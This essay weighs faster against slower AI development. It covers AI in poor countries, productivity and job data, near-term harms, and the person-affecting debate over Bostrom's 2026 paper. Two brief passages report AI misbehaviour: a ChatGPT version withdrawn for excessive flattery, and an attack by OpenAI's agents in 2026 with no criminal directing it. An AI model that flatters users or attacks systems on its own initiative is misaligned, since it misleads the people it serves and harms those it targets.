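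These averages don't describe the very poor well. Nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity and an internet connection, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025), and in some of the least developed countries fewer than one working-age person in ten uses it. People in Malawi and Laos use AI even less than their incomes and internet access would predict, probably because AI models work less well in their languages.

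Differences in how much people use AI are larger still. In Anthropic's *Economic Index* for September 2025, Singapore's share of the use of the company's model Claude was 4.6 times its share of working-age people. The ratio was 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria, so working-age Singaporeans used Claude about 23 times as much per person as working-age Nigerians. These figures cover only one company's product, and many Africans may use something else, since the Chinese company DeepSeek has been becoming more popular there, according to The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate*.

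In January, Anthropic (2026) reported that a country with 1 percent more income per person uses Claude about 0.7 percent more per person. At that rate, a country ten times as rich would use Claude about five times as much per person. But Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalyzed the company's data and found that the pattern doesn't hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests those countries needn't become rich before their people can use AI. However, use can be very uneven within a country. India accounts for 5.8 percent of all Claude use, second only to the United States, but Anthropic describes adoption there as concentrated.

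### Trials in clinics, schools and small businesses

Some people expect AI to help the poor quickly because software costs little to copy and poor countries have the greatest shortage of the expertise it can supply. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the rich countries of the OECD. Training enough doctors to close that gap would take decades, while a clinic with a computer can start using an AI model in a day.

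The best test so far took place in 16 clinics around Nairobi run by the company Penda Health. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and do much of the work of doctors. AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checked what the officers typed and flagged possible mistakes. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer named Njeri who heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest and, with the tool's help, referred the child to a specialist. The specialist confirmed a heart defect, and Njeri said the child would otherwise have just gone home.

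In an earlier study by Penda and OpenAI, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), which covered nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. But a mistake in a patient's record may not affect her health, so Agweyu and colleagues ran a larger test of outcomes, funded by the Gates Foundation, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, followed their 9,691 patients for 14 days, and had experts judge whether each treatment had failed.

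Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, with a plausible range of 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The trial therefore doesn't show that the tool helped patients get better, and it makes a large benefit within two weeks unlikely.

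The tool did improve diagnoses and treatment plans, according to experts who judged them from the notes. Patients may not have benefited more partly because clinicians often disregarded the tool's advice. The experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool raised its most serious kind of alert. They considered the advice safe and appropriate in 92 percent of these cases, but clinicians followed it fully in only 20 percent. Penda already audits its clinicians' work, so clinics with poorer care might have gained more. The tool also used GPT-4o, which is far behind current models.

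The trial couldn't measure an effect on deaths because only six patients died. The researchers cite calculations that detecting a modest effect on such rare outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients. A trial that large would be worthwhile, because even a small fall in deaths would make AI assistance one of the cheapest ways to save lives. Running the model cost 4 cents per patient, and the AI group spent 15 cents less on antibiotics. At 4 cents a visit, using it once a year for each of sub-Saharan Africa's 1.3 billion people would cost about $50 million, not counting computers, electricity or clinicians.

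In 2024, a World Bank team tested AI tutoring in secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Students chosen by lottery spent six weeks practicing English with Microsoft's Copilot in after-school sessions supervised by a teacher. Their English scores rose by about 0.23 standard deviations compared with students who weren't chosen. The researchers equated the overall gains with one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling, a figure that reflects how little students usually learn in a year as much as the software's effect. Students who were already doing well gained the most.

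Business advice has been less successful. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser on WhatsApp, while a comparison group received a standard business guide. On average, the adviser had no clear effect on profits or revenue. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15 percent, but struggling ones did about 8 percent worse. The struggling owners asked for help with harder problems, and may have been unable to tell good advice from bad.

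In both of these trials, the people who started ahead gained the most, which suggests that AI may not help the poorest first. AI that requires very little of its users may be an exception. In 2025, India's government texted AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers. The forecasts can help farmers choose when to plant, and an old phone is enough to receive them.

All of these programs used modest systems. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that developing countries can gain most from affordable "small AI" designed for particular tasks and local languages, rather than from building frontier models. If so, a pause on frontier systems would delay few of these benefits in the near term. It might give engineers more time to adapt existing models, though it could also slow the fall in prices that makes such projects affordable.

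### Growth, and the jobs that produced it

Economic growth can save the lives of people who never use AI. In *Wealthier Is Healthier* (1996), Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers estimated that when income in a developing country rises by 1 percent, child mortality eventually falls by 0.2 to 0.4 percent. They attributed more than half a million child deaths in 1990 alone to the developing world's poor growth in the 1980s. This is one of the few published estimates of deaths from slow growth.

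Their range gives a rough idea of how an AI delay might affect sub-Saharan Africa, where about 2.8 million children under five die each year. If AI eventually changes incomes there by some percentage, a one-year delay would postpone the resulting change in deaths by a year.

| Eventual effect of AI on incomes | Extra child deaths from a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| 5% higher | 28,000 to 55,000 |
| 20% higher | 100,000 to 200,000 |
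| Twice as high | 370,000 to 690,000 |
| 5% lower | 29,000 to 59,000 fewer |

The last row is included because AI might make some poor countries poorer. For decades, the most reliable way out of poverty was to sell the work of low-paid people to richer countries. China's growth began with farm reforms, but factory exports then employed tens of millions of people who had left the land. Bangladesh did something similar with clothing, India with software and the Philippines with call centers. If machines can do this work more cheaply than people in Dhaka or Manila, companies have less reason to hire there. Before the current AI boom, the economist Dani Rodrik found that developing countries were already losing factory jobs at much lower incomes than Britain or South Korea did.

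Several economic models predict a widening gap between rich and poor countries. In a 2020 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Cristian Alonso and colleagues modeled a rich and a poor region in which robots can replace workers. Robots save more money where wages are high, so companies in the rich region install more of them. Those robots make new equipment there very profitable, so investment moves from the poor region to the rich one. The poor region's income can fall for a time even as the world as a whole gets richer. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz also warn that AI could erode the advantage of cheap labor and lower the prices poor countries get for their exports. In a 2025 IMF model, low-income countries still grow faster with AI than without it, but the boost in advanced economies could be more than twice as large. Anthropic has also warned that uneven use of AI could reverse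 poor countries' recent tendency to catch up, according to Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025).

There are also good arguments that the gains would reach poor countries in time. In a model by Robert Lucas, countries that industrialize late grow faster than the pioneers because they can copy methods that others spent generations inventing. South Korea fits this pattern. AI could make copying much easier, since a factory manager in Ethiopia could ask it how to run a production line instead of hiring a foreign engineer. Poor countries would also get cheaper imports, and a richer world would buy more of their copper and coffee.

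A study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond shows how hard it is to predict AI's effect on outsourcing. They followed about 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their company introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour, and the least experienced improved by about 30 percent. Filipino call centers could win more business because each agent gets more done, but companies could also hire fewer agents or eventually replace them. The AI in the study dates from 2020 and 2021, and today's AI can do much more of the job by itself.

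Most of the very poorest people grow food or work for themselves, so few would lose an outsourcing job to AI. The greater danger is that their children will have no such job to move into. AI will probably raise incomes in most poor countries, but by less than in rich ones and with serious losses in a few places that depend on outsourcing. The middle rows of the table would then be more realistic for sub-Saharan Africa than the last row, but nobody can yet say which middle row is closest. Governments could also get more of the gains to poor countries by taxing AI profits and sending some of the money abroad, although recent cuts to aid don't make that look likely.

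### Whether the poor should want an earlier launch

Bostrom makes a prioritarian argument for launching superintelligence earlier, because poor and sick people have less to lose and less time to wait. This argument assumes that the poor would benefit about as soon as everyone else. He mentions that citizens of the country leading AI development might benefit more than others, but says that such questions are outside the scope of his paper. They matter a great deal to his conclusion, because if superintelligence did nothing for a woman in Chad, the launch would only expose her to the risk of extinction, and she should want it never to happen.

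More plausibly, she would benefit late. The table uses Bostrom's example of a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, with future years discounted at 3 percent. It adds a lag between the launch and the fall in a person's death rate.

| Remaining life without superintelligence | Lag between launch and cures | Best wait before launch |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 10 years | 5.9 years |
| 35 years | 10 years | 4.9 years |
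| 35 years | 13 years | 6.0 years |
| 35 years | 30 years | 13.5 years |

The first two rows support Bostrom. A poorer person with 35 years left should want a launch about a year earlier than a richer person with 40, if both would get the cures at the same time. But if the cures reached the poorer person only three years later, this difference would disappear. With a lag of 30 years, the poorer person should want to wait more than twice as long as the richer one. HIV treatment and the first pneumococcal vaccine both took more than three extra years to reach Africa.

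Most of this effect comes from discounting. Someone who cared equally about every future year would want to wait only about a year, even with a 30-year lag. But there is little reason to expect poor people to discount less than rich people, since a family that may not have enough to eat this month has good reason to care more about this month than about later ones.

Bostrom's argument still holds if superintelligence would improve poor people's lives much more than rich people's. Suppose that once the benefits arrived, each year of a poor person's life became five times as good as it is now. An immediate launch at a 20 percent risk would then be best for her, even if the benefits took 30 years to reach her. A fivefold improvement isn't absurd for someone living on less than $3.00 a day, but she would have to receive a large share of the new wealth. Superintelligence might also shorten the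 lag by running clinics and supply chains as well as inventing drugs. That would remove some of the obstacles that delayed HIV treatment, but not governments' unwillingness to pay.

It also matters who counts as worst off. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die of a genetic disease at 30 unless treated, but there is only one dose of the treatment. He thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim to it, since both face equally short lives. On this view, how badly off someone is depends on the total length of their life. Bostrom admits that he hasn't worked out what this implies for poor countries, where many infants die.

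A prioritarian who judges how well off people are by how many years they live should give the greatest weight to children who die before they turn five, and existing care could save most of them now. Concern for the worst off is therefore a stronger reason to pay for that care than to hurry superintelligence. Governments could do both, but a country that cuts health aid while citing the world's poor as a reason to race toward AI is letting some of them die in the meantime.

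## Whether faster AI does more good than harm in the next few years

Most deaths that a delay might cause would come a decade or more from now, but AI already affects people's work, income and safety. Someone who sets extinction risk aside may therefore ask whether faster AI would help people over the next few years. This differs from asking whether AI is good overall, since a technology can do much more good than harm and still spread too fast.

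Suppose that AI in use brings benefits worth b each year and does continuing harm worth h, such as fraud. A one-year delay forgoes b − h. It may also reduce the one-off costs of the change, such as layoffs, by an amount a, because people have longer to prepare. Over this short period, the delay does more good than harm only if

a > b − h.

Layoffs that happen in 2029 instead of 2028 add little to a. A slower pace has to make them fewer or less damaging.

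### Output and productivity

The US economy grew by 2.1 percent over the year to the second quarter of 2026, close to its long-run trend, according to Li's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. That figure includes data center construction, which counts as output even if the data centers never benefit anyone.

Labor productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better guide to whether AI is helping. It rose at an annual rate of 1.4 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026) and 3.6 percent in the third (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). Quarterly growth is erratic, but over the full year to the third quarter, productivity rose 2.1 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).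 That is no faster than the average of 2.2 percent that the Bureau reported earlier in 2026 for the current business cycle, which began before ChatGPT existed.

Productivity has grown faster since 2023, but AI may not be the main reason. Li calculates that it rose by 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5 percent from 2005 to 2022. More than half of the recent growth, 1.3 percentage points, came from investment, some of it in AI, and from using workers and equipment more intensively. Better technology and methods, which economists call total factor productivity, contributed 0.7 points, up from 0.5. Of the four industries that use AI most, only professional services increased its contribution unusually fast.

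The timing of the acceleration also makes it harder to credit AI. The economist Chad Syverson (2026) doubts that AI alone started it. EIG, the research group that published his paper, points out that the acceleration dates from about mid-2022, when AI investment was still small relative to the economy and Americans were changing jobs and founding companies at unusually high rates.

A productivity boom is still possible. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) puts the chance that one has begun at 57 percent judging by labor productivity, but only 21 percent judging by total factor productivity. The two measures diverged similarly in the mid-1990s, shortly before the computer boom became obvious. Company executives expect gains, and about 95 percent of what they say about AI and productivity on earnings calls refers to the future, according to the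 St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity*.

Evidence from individual companies is more favorable. ITIF describes a study by Tania Babina and colleagues that compared firms by how quickly AI specialists grew as a share of their staff. Firms where that share grew one standard deviation faster increased their total factor productivity by an extra 7.5 percentage points between 2018 and 2024. However, well-run firms may be more likely to hire AI specialists, and most of the period came before the current kind of AI.

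Two studies of programmers suggest why gains from AI at work may not show up in national figures. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered staff to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer did double, and the firm later reversed no larger a share of them. But developers can meet such a target partly by splitting their work into smaller changes. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. If the bottleneck is people's capacity to review, finish and use software, faster AI development will add less than the coding figures suggest.

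The value of getting AI a year earlier depends on how much it will add to future growth. Most private-sector economists expect generative AI to add 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth over the next decade, according to the bank BMO, while Anthropic expects 1.0 to 1.2. If a ten-year boost starts a year late, output is lower by that percentage in each of the ten years and then catches up. In the US economy of roughly $30 trillion, delaying a 0.2-point boost would cost $60 billion a year, or about $175 per American, and delaying a 1.1-point boost would cost $330 billion a year, or almost $1,000 per American.

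Workers may not receive much of this. In the third quarter, labor cost per unit of output fell at a rate of 0.7 percent while productivity rose at 3.6 percent, which implies that hourly pay rose at about 2.9 percent. Inflation was 3.7 percent in July, so an hour's pay probably bought slightly less than before. AI contributed a little to that inflation. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists at the Federal Reserve Board, reports that demand from data centers has raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to affect the headline rate.

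### Missing jobs and lower pay

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005 to 2019 trend would predict, according to a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarizes the report. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The decline has come mostly from employers no longer hiring rather than from layoffs.

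The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the gap. The decline also began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies had reorganized around it. Job advertisements provide better evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. This comparison is still imperfect, because technology companies both use AI heavily and overhired during the pandemic.

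Other researchers disagree about whether AI has affected jobs at all. Brookings, a think tank, reviewed the evidence and called it inconclusive, and said claims of harm to particular groups were premature. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford institute SIEPR, concludes that AI has had a small effect on total employment but may be partly to blame for new graduates' difficulties. By contrast, Highfill and Samuels (2026), of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, found in their main model that AI was associated with a shift toward younger and less educated workers. The result was less robust when they changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread.

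AI might lower pay instead of employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared occupations where people use Claude a lot with those where they use it little. After 2023, real wage growth in the first group fell by 6.7 percent relative to the second, with no detectable loss of jobs. The relative drop was larger for the worst-paid quarter of workers, and there was no significant effect for top earners. But low-paid Americans had received unusually large raises just after the pandemic, and the end of those raises could look like an effect of AI.

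If AI is reducing entry-level hiring, a slower pace would mostly postpone the problem. It would still help some people, such as a student who chose accounting in 2023 but could have chosen another field with more warning.

### Whether losing a job shortens people's lives

In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter linked Pennsylvania workers' employment records to death records. Among men with long service who lost their jobs in mass layoffs, mostly in the early 1980s, the death rate was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected in the following year and still 10 to 15 percent higher twenty years later. If that increase persisted, a man laid off at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life.

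Failing to get a first job may be harmful too. Hannes Schwandt and von Wachter found that Americans who entered the labor market during the recession of the early 1980s died at higher rates in middle age than people who entered in better years. The missing jobs of 2026 are more like entering the labor market in a recession than like being laid off.

However, death rates in the whole population tend to fall in recessions. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues estimated that each additional percentage point of unemployment in the Great Recession lowered the American death rate by about 0.5 percent, partly because less economic activity meant cleaner air. This offers little reassurance about AI, which could put people out of work without reducing activity at factories and power stations.

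If a faster pace caused a million more layoffs as harmful as those in Pennsylvania, the workers would lose 1 to 1.5 million life-years. A one-year delay in curing diseases that cause 30 percent of the world's deaths would result in the loss of about 240 million life-years. Even a very large wave of layoffs would therefore be a weak argument against faster AI if AI were about to deliver such cures. But AI almost certainly won't deliver cures on that scale in the next few years, and until it does, the layoffs could be the larger effect.

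### Mental health, fraud and cyberattacks

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, since about one American adult in twenty seriously considers suicide in a given year. Several families have sued OpenAI over the deaths of relatives, and some of the transcripts are disturbing, but individual cases can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the total number of suicides.

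Trials of chatbots have had mixed results. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, and the heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may have used it more. At Dartmouth, Michael Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults to a therapy chatbot they had designed or to a waiting list. Symptoms among chatbot users with depression fell by about half, much more than among people on the waiting list.

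Mental health harms probably depend more on how companies design and test chatbots than on how fast AI advances. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering version of ChatGPT days after releasing it and admitted that its checks had missed the problem. A few more weeks of testing might have prevented this. But a long halt to new models could also do harm by delaying improvements. Later that year, OpenAI reported that an updated model gave 65 to 80 percent fewer unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations.

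AI makes fraud easier. In a 2024 experiment by Fredrik Heiding and colleagues, 54 percent of people clicked a link in a personalized email that AI had researched and written. Emails written by human experts did equally well, while 12 percent of people clicked the link in a generic scam email. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI for 2024, a third more than the year before, but that total doesn't show how much of the increase was due to AI. Slowing AI development would do little to reduce fraud, since criminals can keep using the models they already have, though it might give banks more time to improve their checks.

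The pace of AI development matters more for cyberattacks, because each more capable model may find flaws that earlier ones missed. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organizations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. No criminal was behind the attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026. Even before AI could have done much to help attackers, ransomware attacks on American hospitals led to the deaths of 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021, according to an estimate by Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay.

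Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Delaying general release by some months helps if hospitals and software companies get access first, but it helps much less if a competitor releases a similar model in the meantime.

### Whether people cope better with gradual change

Supporters of a slower pace argue that workers and institutions can adapt to almost anything given enough time. For example, suppose an occupation has a million workers, 30,000 of whom retire each year, and AI eliminates a fifth of the jobs. If this takes four years, 200,000 jobs disappear but 120,000 people retire, so 80,000 people lose their jobs. If it takes eight years, 240,000 people retire, so employers don't have to dismiss anyone and can still hire 40,000 newcomers.

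In this example, the loss remains at a slower pace, but most of it falls on young people who would have replaced the retirees. A 22-year-old can usually choose another career more easily than a 50-year-old.

*Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million American workers may have to change occupation over the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million that depends partly on how fast employers automate. Only about one in seven of them could move with little or no retraining. About 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential, and even a good course can't turn a cashier into a nurse in a few months. Change could also come sooner than McKinsey expects. One in five white-collar jobs could disappear within four years, according to *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026), a report on three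 levels of disruption outlined by Anthropic. That would be more than 6 million jobs, based on Burning Glass's count of white-collar jobs.

*AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary who co-founded RAISE US, fears unemployment high enough to "destabilize our country and our democracy." The group has raised more than $500 million for training and other programs, or about $45 for each of the 11 million workers in McKinsey's figure.

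Several economists have built models that favor gradual automation. In *Inefficient Automation*, Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi model workers who need time to find new occupations and can't borrow enough to live on meanwhile. Firms ignore this hardship when they decide how fast to automate. The best policy in the model is to slow automation while workers change occupations, without reducing it in the long run. Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo reach a similar conclusion in *Optimal Gradualism* and propose temporary taxes on the new technology.

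These models support slowing the use of AI in particular jobs, which is different from halting the training of new systems. A tax on software that replaces clerks wouldn't delay a system that helps doctors. Governments could also let AI spread quickly and compensate the people who lose out. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, doubts that cash is enough. Irwin and Brown report that he wants governments to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on creating jobs in care, education and public services, because plentiful jobs give workers the power to demand better pay.

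Opponents of a slowdown reply that gradual change also prolongs any harm AI could relieve, such as the suffering of a depressed woman waiting months for a therapist. Road accidents are a clearer example. Over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 85 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of roads, according to Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo. Nearly 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year. If driverless cars could eventually prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay in spreading them would lead to almost 20,000 more deaths, while only postponing the loss of taxi drivers' jobs.

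The reply is strong where AI already works and people are waiting for it, but weaker as a defense of racing to build the next general model, since Waymo's expansion depends mainly on cars, permits and public trust. A slower pace also helps only if people prepare during the extra time. Training programs and new safety rules would have to start before the job losses do, and governments rarely act that early.

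### Adding up the effects

The table lists the main ways in which a faster pace could affect people over the next few years.

| Channel | Effect of a faster pace | Evidence that AI is responsible | Sensitivity to pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| US output and productivity | Good | Fair for some firms, weak for the whole economy | Moderate: about $175 to $1,000 per American for each year of a ten-year boost |
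| Software | Good | Strong for code written, weaker for useful products | Low while review and demand are the bottlenecks |
| Medicine | Good | Strong for detection and diagnosis, weak for deaths | Low now, possibly very high later |
| Road safety | Good | Fairly strong, mostly from one company | Low for general models, high for driverless cars |
| Effects in poor countries | Unclear | Mixed trials | Low for small tools, unknown for jobs |
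| White-collar hiring | Bad | Suggestive | Moderate: a slower pace mostly postpones the loss |
| Pay in exposed jobs | Probably bad | Weak | Unknown |
| Deaths after job loss | Bad | Strong for layoffs in general, none yet for AI | High if jobs disappear faster than people retire |
| Users' mental health | Unclear | Individual cases and small trials | Low: design and testing matter more |
| Fraud | Bad | Strong that AI helps, but its share of losses is unknown | Low: criminals can use existing models |
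| Cyberattacks | Bad, at least at first | Strong for particular attacks | High |

Only the first row has a usable range for the value of a year, and the top of that range is more than five times the bottom. The entries for mental health and poor countries can't be added to a total because even their direction is uncertain. The directions for hiring, deaths after job loss, fraud and cyberattacks are clearer, but researchers don't know how much of each AI causes or how much a slower pace would prevent. A single severe cyberattack could also outweigh years of ordinary losses.

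On this evidence, the near-term effects of faster AI are a reasonably good reason for companies to wait briefly before releasing models with new hacking abilities or chatbots they have barely tested on vulnerable users. These waits would prevent some harm and delay the benefits by only weeks or months. The near-term effects don't justify either a rush or a long pause.

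## Whether people who do not yet exist count

Over the next few years, nearly everyone AI helps or harms will already be alive. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later, and whether that is a further loss affects the case for delay more than any other moral question. If only the living count, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is often months or years. His 2003 essay counts everyone who might ever live, and by its reasoning, lowering extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years.

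### Making people happy and making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson gave the person-affecting view its best-known statement in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." On this view, a couple who decide not to have a child wrong nobody, however happy the child would have been, because no one exists who misses out.

Derek Parfit raised the main difficulty for this view, the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a 14-year-old girl who wants a baby now, though she could give a child a much better start if she waited several years. It seems she should wait for her child's sake. But a child conceived years later would be a different person. The child she has now can't complain, as long as his life is worth living, because he would never have existed if she had waited.

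Policies also change who comes into existence. If a country uses up its natural resources, people take different jobs, meet different partners and conceive at different times. After a century or two, nobody alive would have existed under a more careful policy, so nobody can say the wasteful one made them worse off. Parfit thought the policy was wrong anyway, so morality must be about more than effects on particular people.

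A pause in AI development raises the same problem. Suppose that a pause in 2027 delays a cancer cure until 2071, and that a woman born in 2035 dies of cancer in 2070. Without the pause, her parents might never have met. If so, she would not have been born, so the pause did not make her worse off. On a strict person-affecting view, her death therefore does not count as a harm of the delay.

Most people also think it wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but agony, but not wrong to forgo creating a happy one. The philosopher Jeff McMahan called this the asymmetry. One defense is that the miserable child would have a complaint, while a happy child who never exists can't have one. Taken strictly, though, the asymmetry implies that extinction is better than even a wonderful future with one miserable life in it, because future misery counts and future happiness doesn't. Some defenders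 avoid this by holding that happy lives can offset miserable ones, but that the prospect of a happy life gives no one a reason to create it.

### Who counts on a person-affecting view

Bostrom counts only people alive now. Other versions count anyone who will ever exist, including people born after the decision.

| Whose lives count | An unborn person whom a delayed cure would have saved | Happy lives that extinction would prevent |
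|---|---|---|
| People alive now | Doesn't count | Don't count |
| Anyone who will exist | Counts, at least if she would have existed without the delay | Don't count |
| Anyone who could exist (the impersonal view) | Counts | Count |

The choice between the first two rows makes fairly little difference to the death toll of a delay. Children under five account for about 8 percent of deaths, so if AI's treatments were saving lives five years from now, over 90 percent of the people saved would already be alive today. Most people die old, so that share would stay high for decades. It would be much lower for treatments that mainly saved African children.

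The absence of later generations is not a loss under either version. If everyone died in 2035, the people who might have lived in 2100 would never exist, so they wouldn't count. Someone can therefore care about the health of any grandchildren she will later have and still reject the astronomical argument for delay.

The philosopher John Broome found a problem with being neutral about creating people. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with a better life. If neutrality means that the world is equally good with or without the child, then the outcomes with the good life and the better life must be equally good too. But the second is clearly better for the child. Defenders of neutrality can reply that having a child and not having one can't be compared precisely, but then they often can't say whether a policy that changes how many people will exist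 is better or worse.

Counting only people alive now means counting a different group each year. One reader asked Bostrom whether the best launch date would still be a few years away every time someone ran his model, so that the launch never came. This doesn't happen in the basic model, where a recommended wait of 9.4 years becomes 8.4 a year later because safety research has lowered the risk in the meantime. But in reality babies, who can wait longest, replace the people who die. Bostrom accepts that each new generation of decision-makers might find its own reasons to postpone the launch.

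The impersonal view also has unwelcome implications. Its simplest form, which adds up the happiness in all lives, implies that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than 10 billion people with excellent lives. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. The simple form also implies that living people should accept almost any sacrifice to make a vast future slightly more likely. Other impersonal views avoid the repugnant conclusion but have different faults, and Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no theory of population can satisfy a short list of conditions that most people find compelling. Because every view therefore has some absurd implications, one such implication is weak evidence against any particular view.

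### The argument over Bostrom's 2026 paper

Häggström writes that the paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum where Bostrom posted it, objected to its moral starting point. He compared it to advising someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't care whom he kills to avoid death. He thought it was absurd to base policy on indifference to extinction as long as everyone alive has a happy life. He argued that any earlier generation that reasoned this way would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

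Habryka also said that the paper's assumptions determine its answer. If only living people matter, and only AI can give them very long lives, then of course they should accept enormous risks to get it. He complained that the paper often leaves out these conditions and simply states that developing superintelligence is like surgery.

Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, or endorse it all things considered. He wanted to work out its implications because it might be one component of a more plausible view. Philosophers often examine views this way, and he had done the same for the impersonal view in earlier papers. He pointed out that the restriction is in his subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People."

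The comparison with a killer is unfair to people who hold person-affecting views. As another participant said, some of them devote their lives to helping others, but doubt that creating happy people helps anyone. Habryka is right about the presentation, though, because a reader who takes the surgery analogy from the abstract could easily miss how much the argument depends on leaving out future generations.

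Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that even if only living people count, a total of life-years leaves out things they want, such as their children's happiness, the world's survival, and living in a world they understand. In the surgery analogy the patient decides, but Kulveit thought that the paper leaves the decision to a planner who never asks what the patient wants.

Bostrom answered that most people already can't explain how their own devices work, and that AI might make the world easier to understand. He argues in his paper that people's concerns for their families roughly cancel out, since a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake and they may want an earlier one for hers. He said that the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimize existential risk, and that he had set that analysis aside.

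Concern for relatives may cancel out, but that last reply doesn't account for the wish that humanity should continue, since hardly anyone wishes for it to end. Even a modest wish for humanity to continue changes the results a lot. One reader tested this by supposing that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, by accepting a later, safer launch. The table shows the same method applied to two of Bostrom's examples, in which safety research lowers the risk by 10 percent a year.

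| Risk today | Best wait for living people alone | Risk at that launch | Wait if they give up 10% of life expectancy | Risk at that launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 months | 19% | Almost 11 years | 6% |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 19% | Almost 20 years | 6% |

Life expectancy changes slowly near the best launch date, so even a little concern for the future lengthens the waits by about ten years. The extra delay greatly reduces extinction risk and lowers life expectancy only slightly.

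### Whether voters and governments care about future people

Habryka and Bostrom also disagreed about whose view is closer to ordinary politics. Habryka cited climate rules that look decades ahead and plans to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. He thought almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive went on to have a happy life. In his opinion, governments neglect the distant future mainly because they can't predict it, and extinction is one of the few cases in which they can.

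Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they cared only about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for people alive today, and they leave large debts to later generations. Another participant added that birth rates are falling worldwide and that emissions have kept rising through decades of debate.

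These facts are good evidence that people don't care about future people as much as people alive now, but Habryka didn't claim that they do. The facts are only weak evidence that people don't care about future people at all. A couple may have only one child because housing is expensive and still be horrified at the thought of a world without children.

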